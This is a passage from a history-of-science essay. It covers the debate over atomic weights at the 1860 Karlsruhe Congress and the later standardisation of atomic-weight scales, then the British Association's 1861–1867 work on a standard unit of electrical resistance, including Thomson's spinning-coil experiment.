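Kekulé and Cannizzaro opened the discussion. Both distinguished atoms from molecules, but they disagreed about how chemists should identify molecules. Kekulé defined the chemical molecule as the smallest amount of a substance that enters or leaves a reaction. He said chemists should establish it from reactions and use physical measurements such as gas density only as a check. He called the particles of a gas physical molecules, and said they were usually the same as chemical molecules but could be larger. His example was sulphur vapour at 500 °C, in which he thought several chemical molecules were still stuck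 together. Cannizzaro saw no need for a second kind of molecule. He took the molecule to be the particle of the gas, and held that chemists could find its weight from the gas's density, using Avogadro's hypothesis.

If Kekulé was right, "molecular weight" named two different quantities, and chemists could not safely combine results based on reactions with results based on vapour densities. Sal ammoniac, now written NH₄Cl, seemed to be such a case. Its reactions give a weight of 53.5, while its vapour density gives 26.75. Such anomalies had led Gerhardt to stop treating Avogadro's hypothesis as a truth about molecules. Cannizzaro told the Congress that heat splits sal ammoniac into ammonia (17) and hydrochloric acid (36.5), so the vapour is a mixture with an average molecular weight of 26.75. Sulphuric acid was another anomaly. A colleague had just told Cannizzaro that its boiling point hardly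 changed with pressure, which suggested that the acid was decomposing and not simply boiling. Kekulé had noted both substances in his manuscript as striking examples for his own side.

Kekulé also objected on logical grounds that densities could not show that hydrochloric acid contains just one atom each of hydrogen and chlorine. One could multiply HCl and every other formula by the same number, he said, and still agree with all the physical measurements. He was right, but this does not affect a table of atomic weights in which hydrogen is 1, because doubling every formula halves the weight of every atom, including hydrogen.

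In a draft question, the commission asked the assembly to distinguish between the molecule, the smallest quantity that takes part in a reaction, and the atom, the smallest quantity inside a molecule. It also agreed, without debate, that equivalents are empirical and do not depend on ideas about atoms or molecules. That statement was optimistic, since anyone who gave mercury a single equivalent had to choose between 100 and 200. Wurtz suggested postponing discussion of the physical molecule and thought that nearly everyone accepted the difference between molecule and atom, but the assembly debated the definitions on the second day without passing a resolution.

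### Berzelius or Gerhardt

Kekulé told the commission that chemists could use either atoms or equivalents as long as they did not mix them. In modern letters, a chemist who counts atoms writes water as H₂O and ammonia as H₃N. A chemist who uses equivalents writes HO and Hn, where the small n stands for a third of a nitrogen atom, the amount that combines with one hydrogen. Many chemists wrote HO for water and H₃N for ammonia on the same page, so one formula stood for an equivalent and the other for a molecule.

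Jean-Baptiste Dumas, who chaired the commission's last meeting and the final session, said that twenty years earlier Berzelius's table of atomic weights had supported the whole science and been an infallible guide for industry. Nothing had replaced it, he said, and if the disorder continued it would damage teaching, research and the reliability of industrial work. Dumas's own vapour densities had done much to undermine the table. Wurtz proposed returning to Berzelius's principles, adjusted to fit newer facts.

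The secretaries put three questions to the final session: whether chemists should bring their notation into line with advances in the science, whether they should return to Berzelius's principles with some modifications, and whether they should mark new symbols with special signs to distinguish them from those in general use fifteen years before. Adolph Strecker, a member of the commission, told the assembly that the second question had originally named Gerhardt, and that a majority of the commission had replaced his name with Berzelius's.

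Cannizzaro spoke at length against the second question. He said that Berzelius and Gerhardt both wrote water as H₂O, but that the likeness was superficial because Berzelius had never distinguished an element's atoms from its molecules. Gerhardt's system had predicted results that Williamson, Wurtz and others later confirmed by experiment, much as the wave theory of light had in optics.

Cannizzaro then criticised Gerhardt for giving many metals half their proper weight. That put Gerhardt's table in conflict with specific heats and crystal shapes, which inorganic chemists relied on and organic chemists ignored, so the two groups wrote different formulas for the same substance. Doubling the weights of mercury, copper, zinc, lead and tin would remove the conflict. Cannizzaro also offered new evidence from the salts of oxalic acid. Potassium forms three of these salts and barium only two, as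 expected if one barium atom replaces two hydrogen atoms. He admitted that the specific heat of carbon did not fit. He ended by asking the Congress at least not to vote against the new system if it could not agree on it, since most of the active young chemists already used it.

Kekulé said he agreed with all of this except the formula for calomel. He correctly gave it as Hg₂Cl₂ and thought that its molecule split when it turned to vapour. Cannizzaro had explained sal ammoniac in the same way but had not seen that the explanation also applied to calomel.

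### The wish about barred symbols

The third question concerned the bar that some chemists already drew through a letter to show a doubled weight. If a plain O stood for 8, a barred O stood for 16, and if a plain C stood for 6, a barred C stood for 12.

The delegates spent much of the remaining time debating whether to vote at all. Erdmann wanted to drop the first two questions, because chemists could hardly impose a notation by vote. Wurtz said the assembly could settle purely formal questions, but that it was too early to vote on questions of principle. Jean-Baptiste Boussingault pointed out that a vote would express a wish and bind nobody. Alphonse Normandy, from London, objected that the reformers were mostly organic chemists who did not agree among themselves, so it was too early to bring their principles into inorganic chemistry. Cannizzaro thought a vote on the third question pointless.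 William Odling disliked the bars because Berzelius had used them for pairs of atoms, and he thought it illogical to put a sign of divisibility on an indivisible atom. Kekulé replied that the bar would show only that the atomic weight was twice the old one.

Dumas then consulted the Congress, which expressed the wish that chemists introduce barred symbols for atomic weights twice those assumed in the past. He closed the meeting immediately afterwards. Wurtz recorded no vote count, no list of the elements to be doubled, and no decision on the first two questions. The historian Danielle Fauque concludes in *Les résumés*, the abstracts she, Gérard and other historians wrote for a 2010 anniversary meeting, that Karlsruhe produced no firm decision. A second congress, hoped for the following year, never took place. The young Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev gave a warmer account in a letter home.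 He reported that Dumas suggested keeping the old weights for inorganic chemistry and using the new ones for organic, that Cannizzaro objected, and that the great majority sided with Cannizzaro, although nobody voted.

A barred symbol, like the word "inches" or "centimetres" after a length, shows which of two numbers the writer means. It would have ended the confusion that Kekulé described without requiring anyone to change their mind about oxygen, but it could not establish which weight was correct. Even a supporter like Strecker considered the matter far from settled. He promised to use the new weights in his research papers but thought it too soon to put them in elementary textbooks.

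### How the new weights spread

As the meeting ended, Angelo Pavesi, a chemist from Pavia, handed out copies of Cannizzaro's 1858 pamphlet. Santin Filho (2023) considers that the discussions produced few concrete results and credits the pamphlet with the advances that followed. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, Cannizzaro had already sent the pamphlet to fellow chemists in 1858, but most had ignored it.

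Lothar Meyer, a lecturer in Breslau, read his copy of Cannizzaro's pamphlet on the way home, then several times more. "The scales fell from my eyes," he recalled, in a passage that KIT, the university in Karlsruhe, quotes in its history of the Congress. Meyer wrote this some thirty years later, in a German edition of the pamphlet, so he may have remembered his reaction as neater than it was. His influential 1864 textbook is stronger evidence of the pamphlet's effect on him. McConnell, in *Stanislao Cannizzaro*, describes the textbook as building theoretical chemistry on Cannizzaro's propositions.

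Mendeleev needed less persuading. Elena Zaitseva, another contributor to *Les résumés*, notes that by 1856 he was calculating molecular weights from gas densities with Avogadro's law, and had criticised Gerhardt for applying it inconsistently. Several other Russians adopted Cannizzaro's weights within five years of the Congress. French readers had a sympathetic report by Louis Grandeau, who attended the Congress, and British chemists could read it in *Chemical News*.

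Textbooks by Meyer and Mendeleev then brought the weights to a much wider public (Holden, 2004, *Atomic Weights and the International Committee*). Both men also arranged the elements by weight and found that similar ones recurred at intervals, a pattern that the older figures would have hidden. Gerhardt's figures, for example, put calcium at 20, just after fluorine at 19, although it belongs after potassium at 39. Discovering the pattern required correct weights but not common ones, because a single chemist with Cannizzaro's table could have seen it while everyone else went on using equivalents. Common weights were needed only for others to accept the periodic table.

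### The French chemists who kept equivalents

Chemists in France split into two camps, the atomists around Wurtz and the equivalentists, who went on using equivalent weights for decades. Marcellin Berthelot, the most powerful equivalentist, and Henri Sainte-Claire Deville had both stayed away from Karlsruhe. Catherine Kounelis, who also wrote for the 2010 meeting, finds it hard to understand how the division lasted so long. The atomists kept arguing their case. In 1866 Édouard Grimaux, a pharmacist who had become an atomist through reading Gerhardt, defended a thesis called *Équivalents, atomes, molécules* that carefully defined the three words.

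The equivalentists distrusted atoms, which nobody could observe, and thought that equivalents committed them only to facts. The philosopher and historian Alan Chalmers shows in *Transforming Atomic Chemistry into an Experimental Science* that a chemist can read H₂O as two portions of hydrogen to one of oxygen, with the portions as large as one likes, and can explain every substitution reaction of the period without mentioning atoms. Someone who doubted that atoms existed could therefore have used the new weights instead of the old ones without giving up that doubt.

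The French division also offers a rough test of how much common weights mattered, because both camps worked in the same country over the same years. Berthelot measured the heat given off in many reactions, and his notation did him little harm, since anyone can convert the heat of forming 9 grams of water into the heat of forming 18. Notation mattered more in studying how atoms are arranged in space. In 1874 Joseph Achille Le Bel, who had worked in Wurtz's laboratory, and the Dutch chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff independently explained why some substances with identical formulas behave differently towards light, by considering how four different groups can be placed around one carbon atom. This idea is awkward even to state in a system where carbon weighs 6 and always appears in pairs. The holdouts therefore kept up in some branches of chemistry and fell behind in others, which fits the mild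 version of the precondition claim. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people who distrusted atoms had little reason to wonder how they were arranged, whatever weights they used.

### Was Karlsruhe a turning point?

Historians disagree about the influence of the Congress. Traditional accounts credit it and Cannizzaro's pamphlet with changing chemistry together. Whitcombe, in *Cannizzaro, Stanislao*, calls them a major turning point, and KIT writes of a decisive influence on Meyer and Mendeleev. Other historians have called the meeting a failure. Luigi Cerruti, who reviews the disagreement in *Les résumés*, takes the favorable view because of the effect on three chemists from different countries, Odling, Meyer and Mendeleev. But of the three, only Meyer seems to have been converted, since Cannizzaro said in his speech that Odling would have proposed Gerhardt's changes if Gerhardt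 had not, and Mendeleev had been using Avogadro's law for years.

The historian Alan Rocke argued in 1984 that the reform was well advanced before the Congress met. On his account, which Chalmers summarises, organic chemists had used reactions to work out virtually unique formulas by about 1860. The composition of acetic acid, for example, fits CH₂O or any multiple of it. Chemists could replace some of its hydrogen with chlorine to make three new acids, with chlorine in the proportions 1 to 2 to 3, so three hydrogens were replaceable by chlorine. A fourth behaved differently, and a metal replaced it when the acid formed a salt. The formula is therefore C₂H₄O₂. With the older C₄H₈O₄, one would expect six chlorinated acids.

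Cannizzaro's remark about the young chemists supports Rocke, and Cannizzaro had no reason to invent it before an audience that knew them. The rest of the minutes suggest that the reform had made less progress outside organic chemistry. A majority of the commission preferred Berzelius's name to Gerhardt's, and Normandy was not the only one who wanted to delay applying the new principles to inorganic substances.

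Chalmers goes further than Rocke and argues that Cannizzaro depended on the organic chemists. In 1858 nobody could be sure that Avogadro's hypothesis was true. Chalmers says the main reason to trust weights derived from it was that they matched those organic chemists had already found from reactions. This is persuasive for carbon and oxygen, but less so for the many metals whose weights in Gerhardt's table Cannizzaro had doubled. Cannizzaro's weights for the metals were also the part of his table most useful to Meyer and Mendeleev.

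Hasok Chang takes a different view from all of these, arguing that the evidence for H₂O was never fully conclusive, that science suffers when people drop alternatives too early, and that chemists had gained a great deal from working with several systems at once. Schummer (2013), reviewing Chang's book, finds most of this convincing but thinks the division into five clear-cut systems is exaggerated, and points out that Chang half concedes this by calling them fictions. The objection has some force, because if the systems shared much of their practice, their success is weaker evidence for the benefits of rivalry. Chang himself gives part of the credit to their shared commitment to tying ideas about atoms to laboratory procedures, a point Schummer finds convincing.

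Chalmers and Chang differ most sharply over whether chemists still had a choice by 1860. Chalmers thinks that reactions had by then settled the formulas, at least in organic chemistry. Chang could reply that a count of hydrogens depends on the reactions tried so far. But by then a chemist who insisted on HO had to explain why oxygen always moved in double portions, and could cite no experiment in which it did not. That falls short of proof, and Wurtz, who favoured the reform, thought in 1860 that the questions of principle were not ripe. It was still a much better reason to change one's weights than a vote of the assembly would have been. Chemists adopted the new weights one at a time, as they became convinced by the argument, which is the order that the inverted version of the precondition claim predicts.

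### Hydrogen = 1 or oxygen = 16

By the 1890s most chemists agreed about formulas, but smaller disagreements over atomic weights were causing trouble in trade. Firms and laboratories used different published values to convert chemical analyses into quantities of goods, so they could get different answers from the same analysis. The American Chemical Society asked Frank Clarke in 1892 to report on a standard table, and the German Chemical Society set up its own committee in 1897. In March 1899 the German committee invited other societies to send delegates to an international committee.

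The first dispute was about the unit for atomic weights. Some chemists set hydrogen at 1, as Dalton had, while others set oxygen at 16, which makes hydrogen about 1.008. Clarke and many teachers preferred hydrogen because it is the lightest element and the scale is easy for beginners to understand. Laboratory chemists preferred oxygen because they measured almost every atomic weight against it, directly or indirectly.

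The hydrogen scale (H = 1) and the oxygen scale (O = 16) differed in unit, so a single factor converted one table to the other, but chemists had to measure that factor. Those who set hydrogen at 1 put oxygen at either 15.96 or 15.88. If silver is 108 on the oxygen scale, it is 107.7 on the hydrogen scale with the first figure and 107.2 with the second, without any new measurement of silver. Each new measurement of hydrogen against oxygen would therefore change the whole hydrogen table, but would change little on the oxygen scale except the entry for hydrogen.

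In October 1899, 40 delegates voted for oxygen and 7 for hydrogen, while 2 were content with either. According to Holden, German university teachers then protested, and a further poll of chemists favored hydrogen by 106 to 78. Some people doubted whether a majority could settle a theoretical matter, as Erdmann had in 1860. This time the disagreement was easy to work around, because a small committee of Clarke, Karl Seubert and Edward Thorpe published its tables on both scales and readers used whichever they liked. After another survey, in which 31 members chose oxygen, 2 hydrogen and 9 both, with 17 abstaining, the committee used oxygen alone from 1906.

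A harder problem appeared in 1929, when William Giauque and Herrick Johnston discovered that natural oxygen contains small amounts of two heavier kinds of atom. Physicists set the most common kind at 16, while chemists kept that value for the natural mixture, so "oxygen = 16" had two meanings for three decades. The gap between the two scales also varied, because oxygen from air and oxygen from water have slightly different atomic weights, as Malcolm Dole found. In 1957 the physicist Alfred Nier suggested setting the most common kind of carbon atom at exactly 12. That would shift the chemists' figures by only 42 parts in a million, compared with 275 if they adopted the physicists' oxygen scale. The international union of physicists accepted the proposal in 1960 and the chemists' union in 1961.

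## The British Association's unit of electrical resistance, 1861–1867

At its annual meeting in Manchester in September 1861, a year after the chemists' Karlsruhe Congress, the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee on standards of electrical resistance. Alexander Williamson, the chemist whose work on alcohol and ether had supported the formula H₂O, was one of the six people who signed its first report. The committee had an easier problem than the Congress, because by 1861 most physicists and telegraph engineers agreed on what resistance was and on the law that connects it with current, but disagreed about which piece of metal to compare it with.

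### Current, electromotive force and resistance

A battery drives electricity round a closed loop of conductors, called a circuit. The current is the amount of electricity that passes any point of the loop in a second. The electromotive force is the battery's power to drive a current (engineers now usually call it voltage), and the resistance is the obstacle that the current meets in the wires and in the liquid of the battery itself. The German physicist Georg Simon Ohm worked out in the 1820s how the three are related. The telegraph pioneer Charles Wheatstone explained Ohm's theory to the Royal Society in 1843, when many researchers still did not accept it. Wheatstone, in *The Bakerian Lecture*, wrote the law as

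F = E / R

where F is the current, E the sum of the electromotive forces and R the sum of the resistances. The resistance of a wire is proportional to its length, inversely proportional to its cross-section, and different for different metals.

Suppose one battery cell has an electromotive force of 1 and an internal resistance of 1, in any units. Ten cells connected in series have an electromotive force of 10 and a resistance of 10. One cell and ten cells both produce a current of about 1 through a short thick wire with almost no resistance. But one cell produces a current of 1/101 through a telegraph line with a resistance of 100, while ten produce 10/110, about nine times as much. Electricians had been describing batteries by their "intensity" and "quantity", and could not easily explain such results in those terms. Wheatstone thought these vague notions had obscured important phenomena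 that Ohm's clear ones explained.

Electricians who used Ohm's law could separate the resistance of a circuit from the force that drove the current. Their remaining differences were in units and standards, which are easier to resolve than confusion over what is being measured. Chemists in 1843 had nothing comparable to Ohm's law, and those who published rival atomic weights were often measuring different quantities without knowing it.

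They could also compare resistances without a unit. Wheatstone put an object into a circuit with a galvanometer, in which the current deflects a magnetic needle, and noted the needle's position. He then removed the object and added wire until the needle returned to the same position. The added wire had the same resistance as the object, and he didn't need to know the current to establish this.

He compared electromotive forces in a similar way, by finding how much extra resistance, *r*, brought the needle down from 45° to 40°. If those marks correspond to currents F₁ and F₂, Ohm's law gives

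*r* = E (1/F₂ − 1/F₁)

so *r* is proportional to E. With one, two, three, four and five cells in a row, Wheatstone needed 30, 61, 91, 120 and 150 turns of wire. Single cells of three different sizes needed 30 turns each.

### Why telegraph companies needed to compare resistances

A submarine cable has a copper conductor inside an insulating coat, in those days usually of gutta-percha, a natural latex. If the coat fails, current escapes into the sea, and a repair ship has to know where to look. Engineers can find the fault by measuring resistance from the shore. Let the cable be *L* miles long, with a resistance of *r* per mile, and let the fault be *x* miles from station A. The fault itself has some unknown resistance *f*. With the far end disconnected each time, the two stations measure

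R_A = *rx* + *f* and R_B = *r*(*L* − *x*) + *f*

Subtracting removes *f* and leaves

*x* = *L*/2 + (R_A − R_B)/2*r*

For a 300-mile cable with a resistance of 10 units per mile, readings of 1,500 units at A and 2,500 at B mean the fault is 100 miles from A.

The two readings come from different countries, and each station measures against its own coils. If the coils at B are 4 per cent smaller than those at A, B will report about 2,604, and the ship will go to a spot five miles from the fault. If every coil is 4 per cent too small, including the one used to find *r*, the errors cancel and the ship goes to the right place. Engineers could therefore locate faults with inaccurate coils, provided all the coils were off by the same proportion.

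Resistance also limited how fast a long cable could carry messages. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had argued that a signal's delay grows with the square of the cable's length. The delay also grows with the resistance per mile, so a company that bought bad copper could send and charge for fewer words a day for as long as the cable lasted. Impurities can raise copper's resistance considerably without changing how it looks. A buyer could protect himself by specifying the wire's resistance, but only if he and the manufacturer measured it against the same standard.

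The first Atlantic cable gave investors a reason to care about electrical measurement. The company raised £350,000 in 1856 and promised to have nearly 2,000 miles of cable designed, made, laid and working by the following summer. Crews completed the cable on 5 August 1858, after five failed attempts, but it had stopped working by early September. Hunt (2020), in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, traces part of the trouble to measurement. Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon who ran the company's electrical department, was a keen experimenter who had spent weeks in 1855 testing 1,125 miles of insulated wire. But he used delicate instruments of his own invention, and it was often unclear what he was measuring, so others could not compare his results with their own. Thomson concentrated on resistance and on checking the quality of the cable, as the leading telegraph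 engineers were starting to do.

Whitehouse's results suffered from a difference in the quantity measured, which the company's directors could not have fixed by giving him a better coil. Hunt does not put all the blame on measurement or on Whitehouse, because the company had also worked in a great hurry and with too little money.

### Feet of copper, miles of iron and a column of mercury

Ohm had expressed resistance as a length of wire, according to NIST's history of the unit, and most people who measured it afterwards did the same. Wheatstone's unit was the resistance of one foot of copper wire weighing 100 grains (about 6.5 grams). He fixed the weight rather than the thickness because a diameter 1 per cent too great lowers the resistance by about 2 per cent, and it is easier to weigh a foot of wire accurately than to measure its thickness.

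For large resistances Wheatstone made a set of six coils from very fine wire, two of 50 feet and the others of 100, 200, 400 and 800 feet, with springs for switching each one in or out. He did not trust their measured lengths, so he recommended comparing each coil with the standard wire. Together the 1,600 feet had the same resistance as 218,880 feet of the standard wire, or about 41 miles. In 1848 Moritz Jacobi, a physicist in St Petersburg, tried to spread a common standard by posting colleagues copies of a wire he called an *étalon*. Neither his wire nor Wheatstone's came into general use.

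Telegraph companies preferred longer units. According to IEEE Milestones Wiki's *Standardisation of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867*, engineers calibrated their coils in miles of copper wire in Britain, kilometres of iron wire in France and miles of iron wire in Germany. The mile of wire also varied across the industry because each company chose its own gauge (Jayson, 2015, *The Daniell Cell, Ohm's Law and the Emergence of the International System*).

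Some of these differences were harmless. A foot and a mile of the same wire differ by a factor of 5,280, and anyone can convert one to the other. A difference of standard was much worse, as when two engineers both reported resistances in "miles of copper wire" but had bought their copper from different suppliers.

Engineers had a better standard for electromotive force in the Daniell cell, which John Frederic Daniell invented in 1836. It has a copper plate in copper sulphate and a zinc plate in zinc sulphate, and it gives a steady voltage of about 1.07 volts in modern units. Wheatstone's cells, a slight modification of Daniell's, gave the same reading at three different sizes. Anyone who followed the recipe could therefore expect much the same result without needing a cell made by someone else.

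Werner Siemens, the Berlin telegraph manufacturer, wanted a standard of resistance that people could reproduce consistently, and in 1860 he proposed a column of pure mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section. Because mercury is a liquid, it does not harden as solid wire does when drawn or wound on a spool, and distillation removes most of its impurities. The difficulty was that glass tubes taper. The maker slid a small drop of mercury along each tube to see how much the drop's length changed, discarded the worst tubes, and weighed the mercury that filled a good one. An ideal column holds one cubic centimetre of mercury, which weighs 13.6 grams at 0 °C. If the bore differed slightly, the maker could calculate the resistance from the length, weight and taper.

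### Why resistance can be a velocity

Carl Friedrich Gauss had found a way to do without such objects in magnetism. In 1832 he wrote the force between two magnetic poles of strengths *p*₁ and *p*₂ at a distance *d* as

force = *p*₁*p*₂/*d*²

with no constant in front. A unit pole is then one that pushes an equal pole, one unit of length away, with one unit of force. As force comes from mass, length and time, no one needs to keep a standard magnet. Gauss called such measurements absolute, meaning that they do not depend on a particular object or material. His colleague Wilhelm Weber extended the method to electricity and in 1851 published a system that included resistance.

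In the electromagnetic version of Weber's system, the magnetic force between currents defines the unit of current. Two long parallel wires a distance *d* apart, each carrying a current *i*, exert a force of 2*i*²/*d* per unit length on each other. The lengths cancel, so *i*² has the dimensions of a force. The current also heats the wire at a rate of *i*²R, which has the dimensions of energy per second, or force multiplied by velocity. R must therefore have the dimensions of a velocity.

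A circuit's resistance, R, equals the speed of a metal rod in the following imagined experiment, although nothing in the wire moves at that speed. The rod slides at speed *v* along two rails a metre apart, cutting across the horizontal part of the Earth's magnetic field, H. This produces an electromotive force of H*v*, and so a current of H*v*/R. The current passes through one metre of wire bent into an arc of one metre radius, with a compass needle at its centre. There the arc produces a magnetic field equal to the current, H*v*/R, at right angles to the Earth's. When the needle points halfway between the two, at 45°, the fields are equal, so R = *v*, the speed at which the rod has to move.

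The Earth's field has dropped out of the answer, and an experimenter in Glasgow and another in Göttingen should therefore get the same result from the same wire, although the field differs between the two cities. (Weber also had an electrostatic system, based on the forces between charges, and the ratio of its units to the electromagnetic ones turned out to matter for the theory of light.)

Absolute measurement was useful before any committee recommended it. From 1859 Fleeming Jenkin, a young engineer at a cable works in Birkenhead, measured the resistance of gutta-percha and copper in absolute units. Thomson could compare Jenkin's results directly with his own 1857 tests of the Atlantic cable and with Weber's measurements of copper in Germany, although the three men had not exchanged resistance coils. Most practical electricians, however, had barely heard of the system.

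### The committee and the mercury unit

Two telegraph engineers, Latimer Clark and Charles Bright, read a paper at the Manchester meeting of 1861 that called for agreed electrical standards, with units named after famous scientists. The Association set up its committee at Thomson's suggestion, and Jenkin became secretary. The first report, in 1862, lists Thomson, Jenkin, Williamson, Wheatstone, the chemist Augustus Matthiessen, who studied how alloys conduct, and the crystallographer William Hallowes Miller. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell was not among those six, although Museu Faraday, a Lisbon collection of physics instruments, puts him in charge of the committee. He appears in the list for 1864, along with Bright, James Joule, Balfour Stewart, Cromwell Varley and Werner Siemens's brother Charles William.

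The committee wanted a unit of convenient size that was metric, stable, reproducible, part of a complete electrical system and consistent with the unit of energy. Siemens's mercury column met most of these conditions, but it had no connection with energy. The heat that a current produces each second is *i*²R if R is in absolute units, but if R is in mercury units, one has to multiply by a conversion factor, which can be found only by measuring the resistance of mercury in absolute units. Physicists needed this factor whenever they studied the relation between electricity, heat and work, though engineers looking for faults never did.

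Siemens also had a good argument. A skilled person could compare two resistances much more exactly than anyone could measure one as a velocity. If the unit were defined as a velocity, each improved measurement would change the value of every coil. Chemists later had the same trouble with the hydrogen scale of atomic weights.

The committee treated the unit and the standard separately. It defined the unit as a velocity. One metre per second was far too small a resistance for telegraph work, so the committee multiplied it by 10⁷, which gave a mile of ordinary telegraph wire a resistance of about ten units. The unit is roughly the speed of a body that travels from the pole to the equator in a second. The committee wanted the standard to be a coil "constructed of very permanent materials", adjusted as closely as possible to 10⁷ metres per second and kept in a national repository. If better experiments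 later showed that the coil's resistance differed from this value, electricians would keep the coil and apply a correction.

Thomson's side won the argument about the unit, but the standard kept much of what Siemens had argued for. An electrician who bought a copy was comparing his wires with a piece of metal, whose relation to a velocity was only as accurate as the experiment that established it. The British unit was also only a few per cent larger than the mercury one. Anyone who had both could measure the ratio once and convert every table, so neither side risked losing its old results. A ratio could not have settled the dispute between Kekulé and Cannizzaro at Karlsruhe, because they disagreed about what a molecule was.

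### The spinning coil

Thomson designed the experiment that connected the coil with the velocity. It replaces the sliding rod with a circular coil that spins about a vertical axis, with a small magnet hanging at its centre. As the coil turns, the Earth's field induces a current in it, and this current deflects the magnet.

Let the coil have *n* turns of radius *a* and spin at an angular speed ω, and let θ be the angle between the plane of the coil and magnetic north. The amount of field passing through the coil is *n*π*a*²H sin θ. The electromotive force is the rate at which this changes, so the current has the size

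*i* = (*n*π*a*²Hω/R) cos θ

At its centre the current produces a field of 2π*ni*/*a*, at right angles to the plane of the coil. The part of this field that points east–west is

(2π*ni*/*a*) cos θ = (2π²*n*²*a*ωH/R) cos² θ

The current reverses every half turn, but by then the coil has turned round as well, so the push on the magnet is always to the same side. The magnet is too sluggish to follow the separate pushes and responds to their average. Over a full turn the average of cos² θ is one half, which makes the average east–west field π²*n*²*a*ωH/R. The north–south part of the coil's field averages to zero. The magnet settles at an angle φ from north, where

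tan φ = (π²*n*²*a*ωH/R)/H = π²*n*²*a*ω/R

and so

R = π²*n*²*a*ω/tan φ

H appears in both the field that deflects the magnet and the field that pulls it back, so it cancels, as it did with the rod. The experimenter has only to count the turns, measure the radius, time the rotation and read an angle. Take 300 turns with a radius of 0.16 metres, an angular speed of 40 radians per second (a little over six turns a second) and a tan φ of 0.057, which is an angle of 3.3°. Then

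R = 9.87 × 300² × 0.16 × 40/0.057 ≈ 10⁸ metres per second

or ten of the committee's units.

That calculation leaves out self-induction. When the current in a coil changes, it induces a further electromotive force in the coil itself, which opposes the change. The current therefore peaks a little late, when the coil has already turned past the best position, and part of its field now acts against the Earth's. If *L* is the coil's self-induction, which in these units is a length, the equation becomes

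R² + ω²*L*(*L* − π²*n*²*a*) = π²*n*²*a*ωR/tan φ

For a coil like the one in the example, *L* might be 400,000 metres. The resistance is then about 9.80 × 10⁷ metres per second instead of 9.97 × 10⁷, a change of 1.7 per cent. Spinning the coil more slowly reduces the correction, but it also reduces the deflection, which makes it harder to read.

Maxwell, Jenkin and Stewart ran the experiment at King's College London in 1863, using a coil with 307 turns of copper wire at an average radius of 0.157 metres. Jenkin turned the coil, and a governor kept its speed steady. Maxwell took the readings through a telescope, watching a scale reflected in a mirror fixed to the magnet. In 1864 they repeated the work with 313 turns and a slightly larger radius. The Science Museum Group still has the rotating coil.

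The experimenters had to make other corrections. The turns of wire did not all have the same radius or lie exactly in the central plane. The silk fibre that held the magnet resisted twisting, and the magnet itself induced currents in the coil. The resistance of copper also rises by about 0.4 per cent for each degree Celsius, so a coil that warmed by two and a half degrees during a run would be 1 per cent out. The experimenters therefore compared the coil before and after a run with one of German silver, an alloy whose resistance changes much less with temperature.

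The committee reported the scatter of its results as a "probable error", the margin within which a result has an even chance of falling. This was 0.24 per cent for 1863 and 0.1 per cent for 1864, and the values for the two years differed by 0.16 per cent. This close agreement could not rule out a shared error, because both series relied on the same method and the same theory of the corrections. A mistake in the self-induction, for example, would have shifted both values in the same direction and left them in agreement. The unit was more than 1 per cent too small, as *On the specific resistance of mercury* later reported.

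### Copies of the standard

By 1865 the committee had made ten standards from several materials, including platinum, alloys of platinum and of gold, and mercury in glass tubes. It had adjusted them all as nearly as possible to 10⁷ metres per second. If one material aged, its resistance would drift from that of the others, whereas ten coils of the same wire might have drifted together unnoticed.

The copies for sale were coils of an alloy of two parts silver to one part platinum. Its resistance changes with temperature at roughly a tenth of copper's rate, so an error of a degree or two in a buyer's thermometer had little effect on accuracy. The wire sat in a ring-shaped copper can filled with paraffin wax. In February 1865 Jenkin wrote to the *Philosophical Magazine* that anyone who sent £2 10s would receive a unit coil and a box. The committee also sent coils to scientists and to the directors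 of public telegraphs in several countries.

A recipient did not have to spin anything, because he could compare his own coils with the new one on a Wheatstone bridge. A current divides between two branches, each made of two resistances in a row, P then Q in one branch and R then S in the other. A galvanometer connects the middle of one branch to the middle of the other. No current passes through it when

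P/Q = R/S

If P and Q are equal, R and S must be equal too. The observer only has to see that the needle is still, so the strength of the battery and the scale of the galvanometer do not affect the result. An electrician with a good bridge could match two coils much more closely than Maxwell and Jenkin could measure one by spinning it. Laboratories with copies of the unit therefore agreed with one another more closely than any of them knew its true value.

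For a cable company, agreement mattered most. Hunt (2020), in *Units and Standards*, describes how standard coils became part of quality control in the factories, which aimed to make a cable that was in effect a chain of standard ohms laid end to end, with the properties of each part on record. An engineer who found a fault years later could use those records even if he had never met the people who made them. Metrologists would call his measurement traceable, because he had checked his coil against a copy, the committee had checked the copy against its standards, and the standards were based on measurements made with a spinning coil in London.

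Hunt judges that electricians could hardly carry precise knowledge from one laboratory or testing room to another until they shared standards. This is convincing for numbers, such as the resistance of a mile of cable or of a sample of gutta-percha, but less convincing for laws, which were already known in different places before 1861. Wheatstone in London confirmed Ohm's law with home-made coils, and Thomson worked out how signals slow down in a long cable several years before the committee met. Absolute units depended on such laws, since nobody could have calculated a resistance from a deflection without Ohm's law and the theory of induction. The electricians had much of their theory first and used it to build the standard, which fits the inverted version of the precondition claim. The standard then made it far easier to pool measurements, which fits the mild version.

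The success of the Atlantic cables of 1865 and 1866 cannot show how useful the new unit was, because Thomson and the leading engineers had begun testing cables carefully in the late 1850s, using whatever coils they had, and the companies improved the cables in the same years. A manufacturer could control quality in his own factory with any coil whose resistance stayed constant, but he needed the committee's coil when dealing with a buyer, a repair crew or a physicist elsewhere.

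The committee's report of 1867 completed the adoption of the unit, then called the "BA unit" or "ohmad", which became the "ohm" in 1872. In 1873 Jenkin wrote in *Electricity and Magnetism* that England could almost be said to have two sciences of electricity, one in the textbooks and a "floating science" known to practical electricians and printed only in scattered papers. A student who had mastered the best treatise would feel lost among these electricians. Jenkin thought their science was much more scientific, because an electrician had to know how much a resistance increased, "or he knows nothing", while a lecturer could be content to say that it increased. He compared this to the difference between quantitative and qualitative analysis in chemistry.

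Jenkin was not neutral. He had been the committee's secretary, and he, Thomson and Varley had made a good deal of money from their telegraph patents. His complaint is still evidence that a common unit does not unify a science by itself, because he made it eight years after the coils went on sale. The electricians who took measurements had adopted the common unit, but teachers had been able to ignore it because they seldom measured anything.

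Jenkin's remedy was to teach the subject in a different order. Textbooks usually began with simple experiments and built up from there, but he found this impossible because he thought a student could not understand a single electrical fact without a general view of the subject and its terms. He therefore started with the meaning of potential, current and resistance, and left the measuring instruments until later. He wrote that the terms "imply no hypothesis", but that explaining them "builds up what may be called a theory".

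## Correcting the ohm and settling it internationally, 1868–1948

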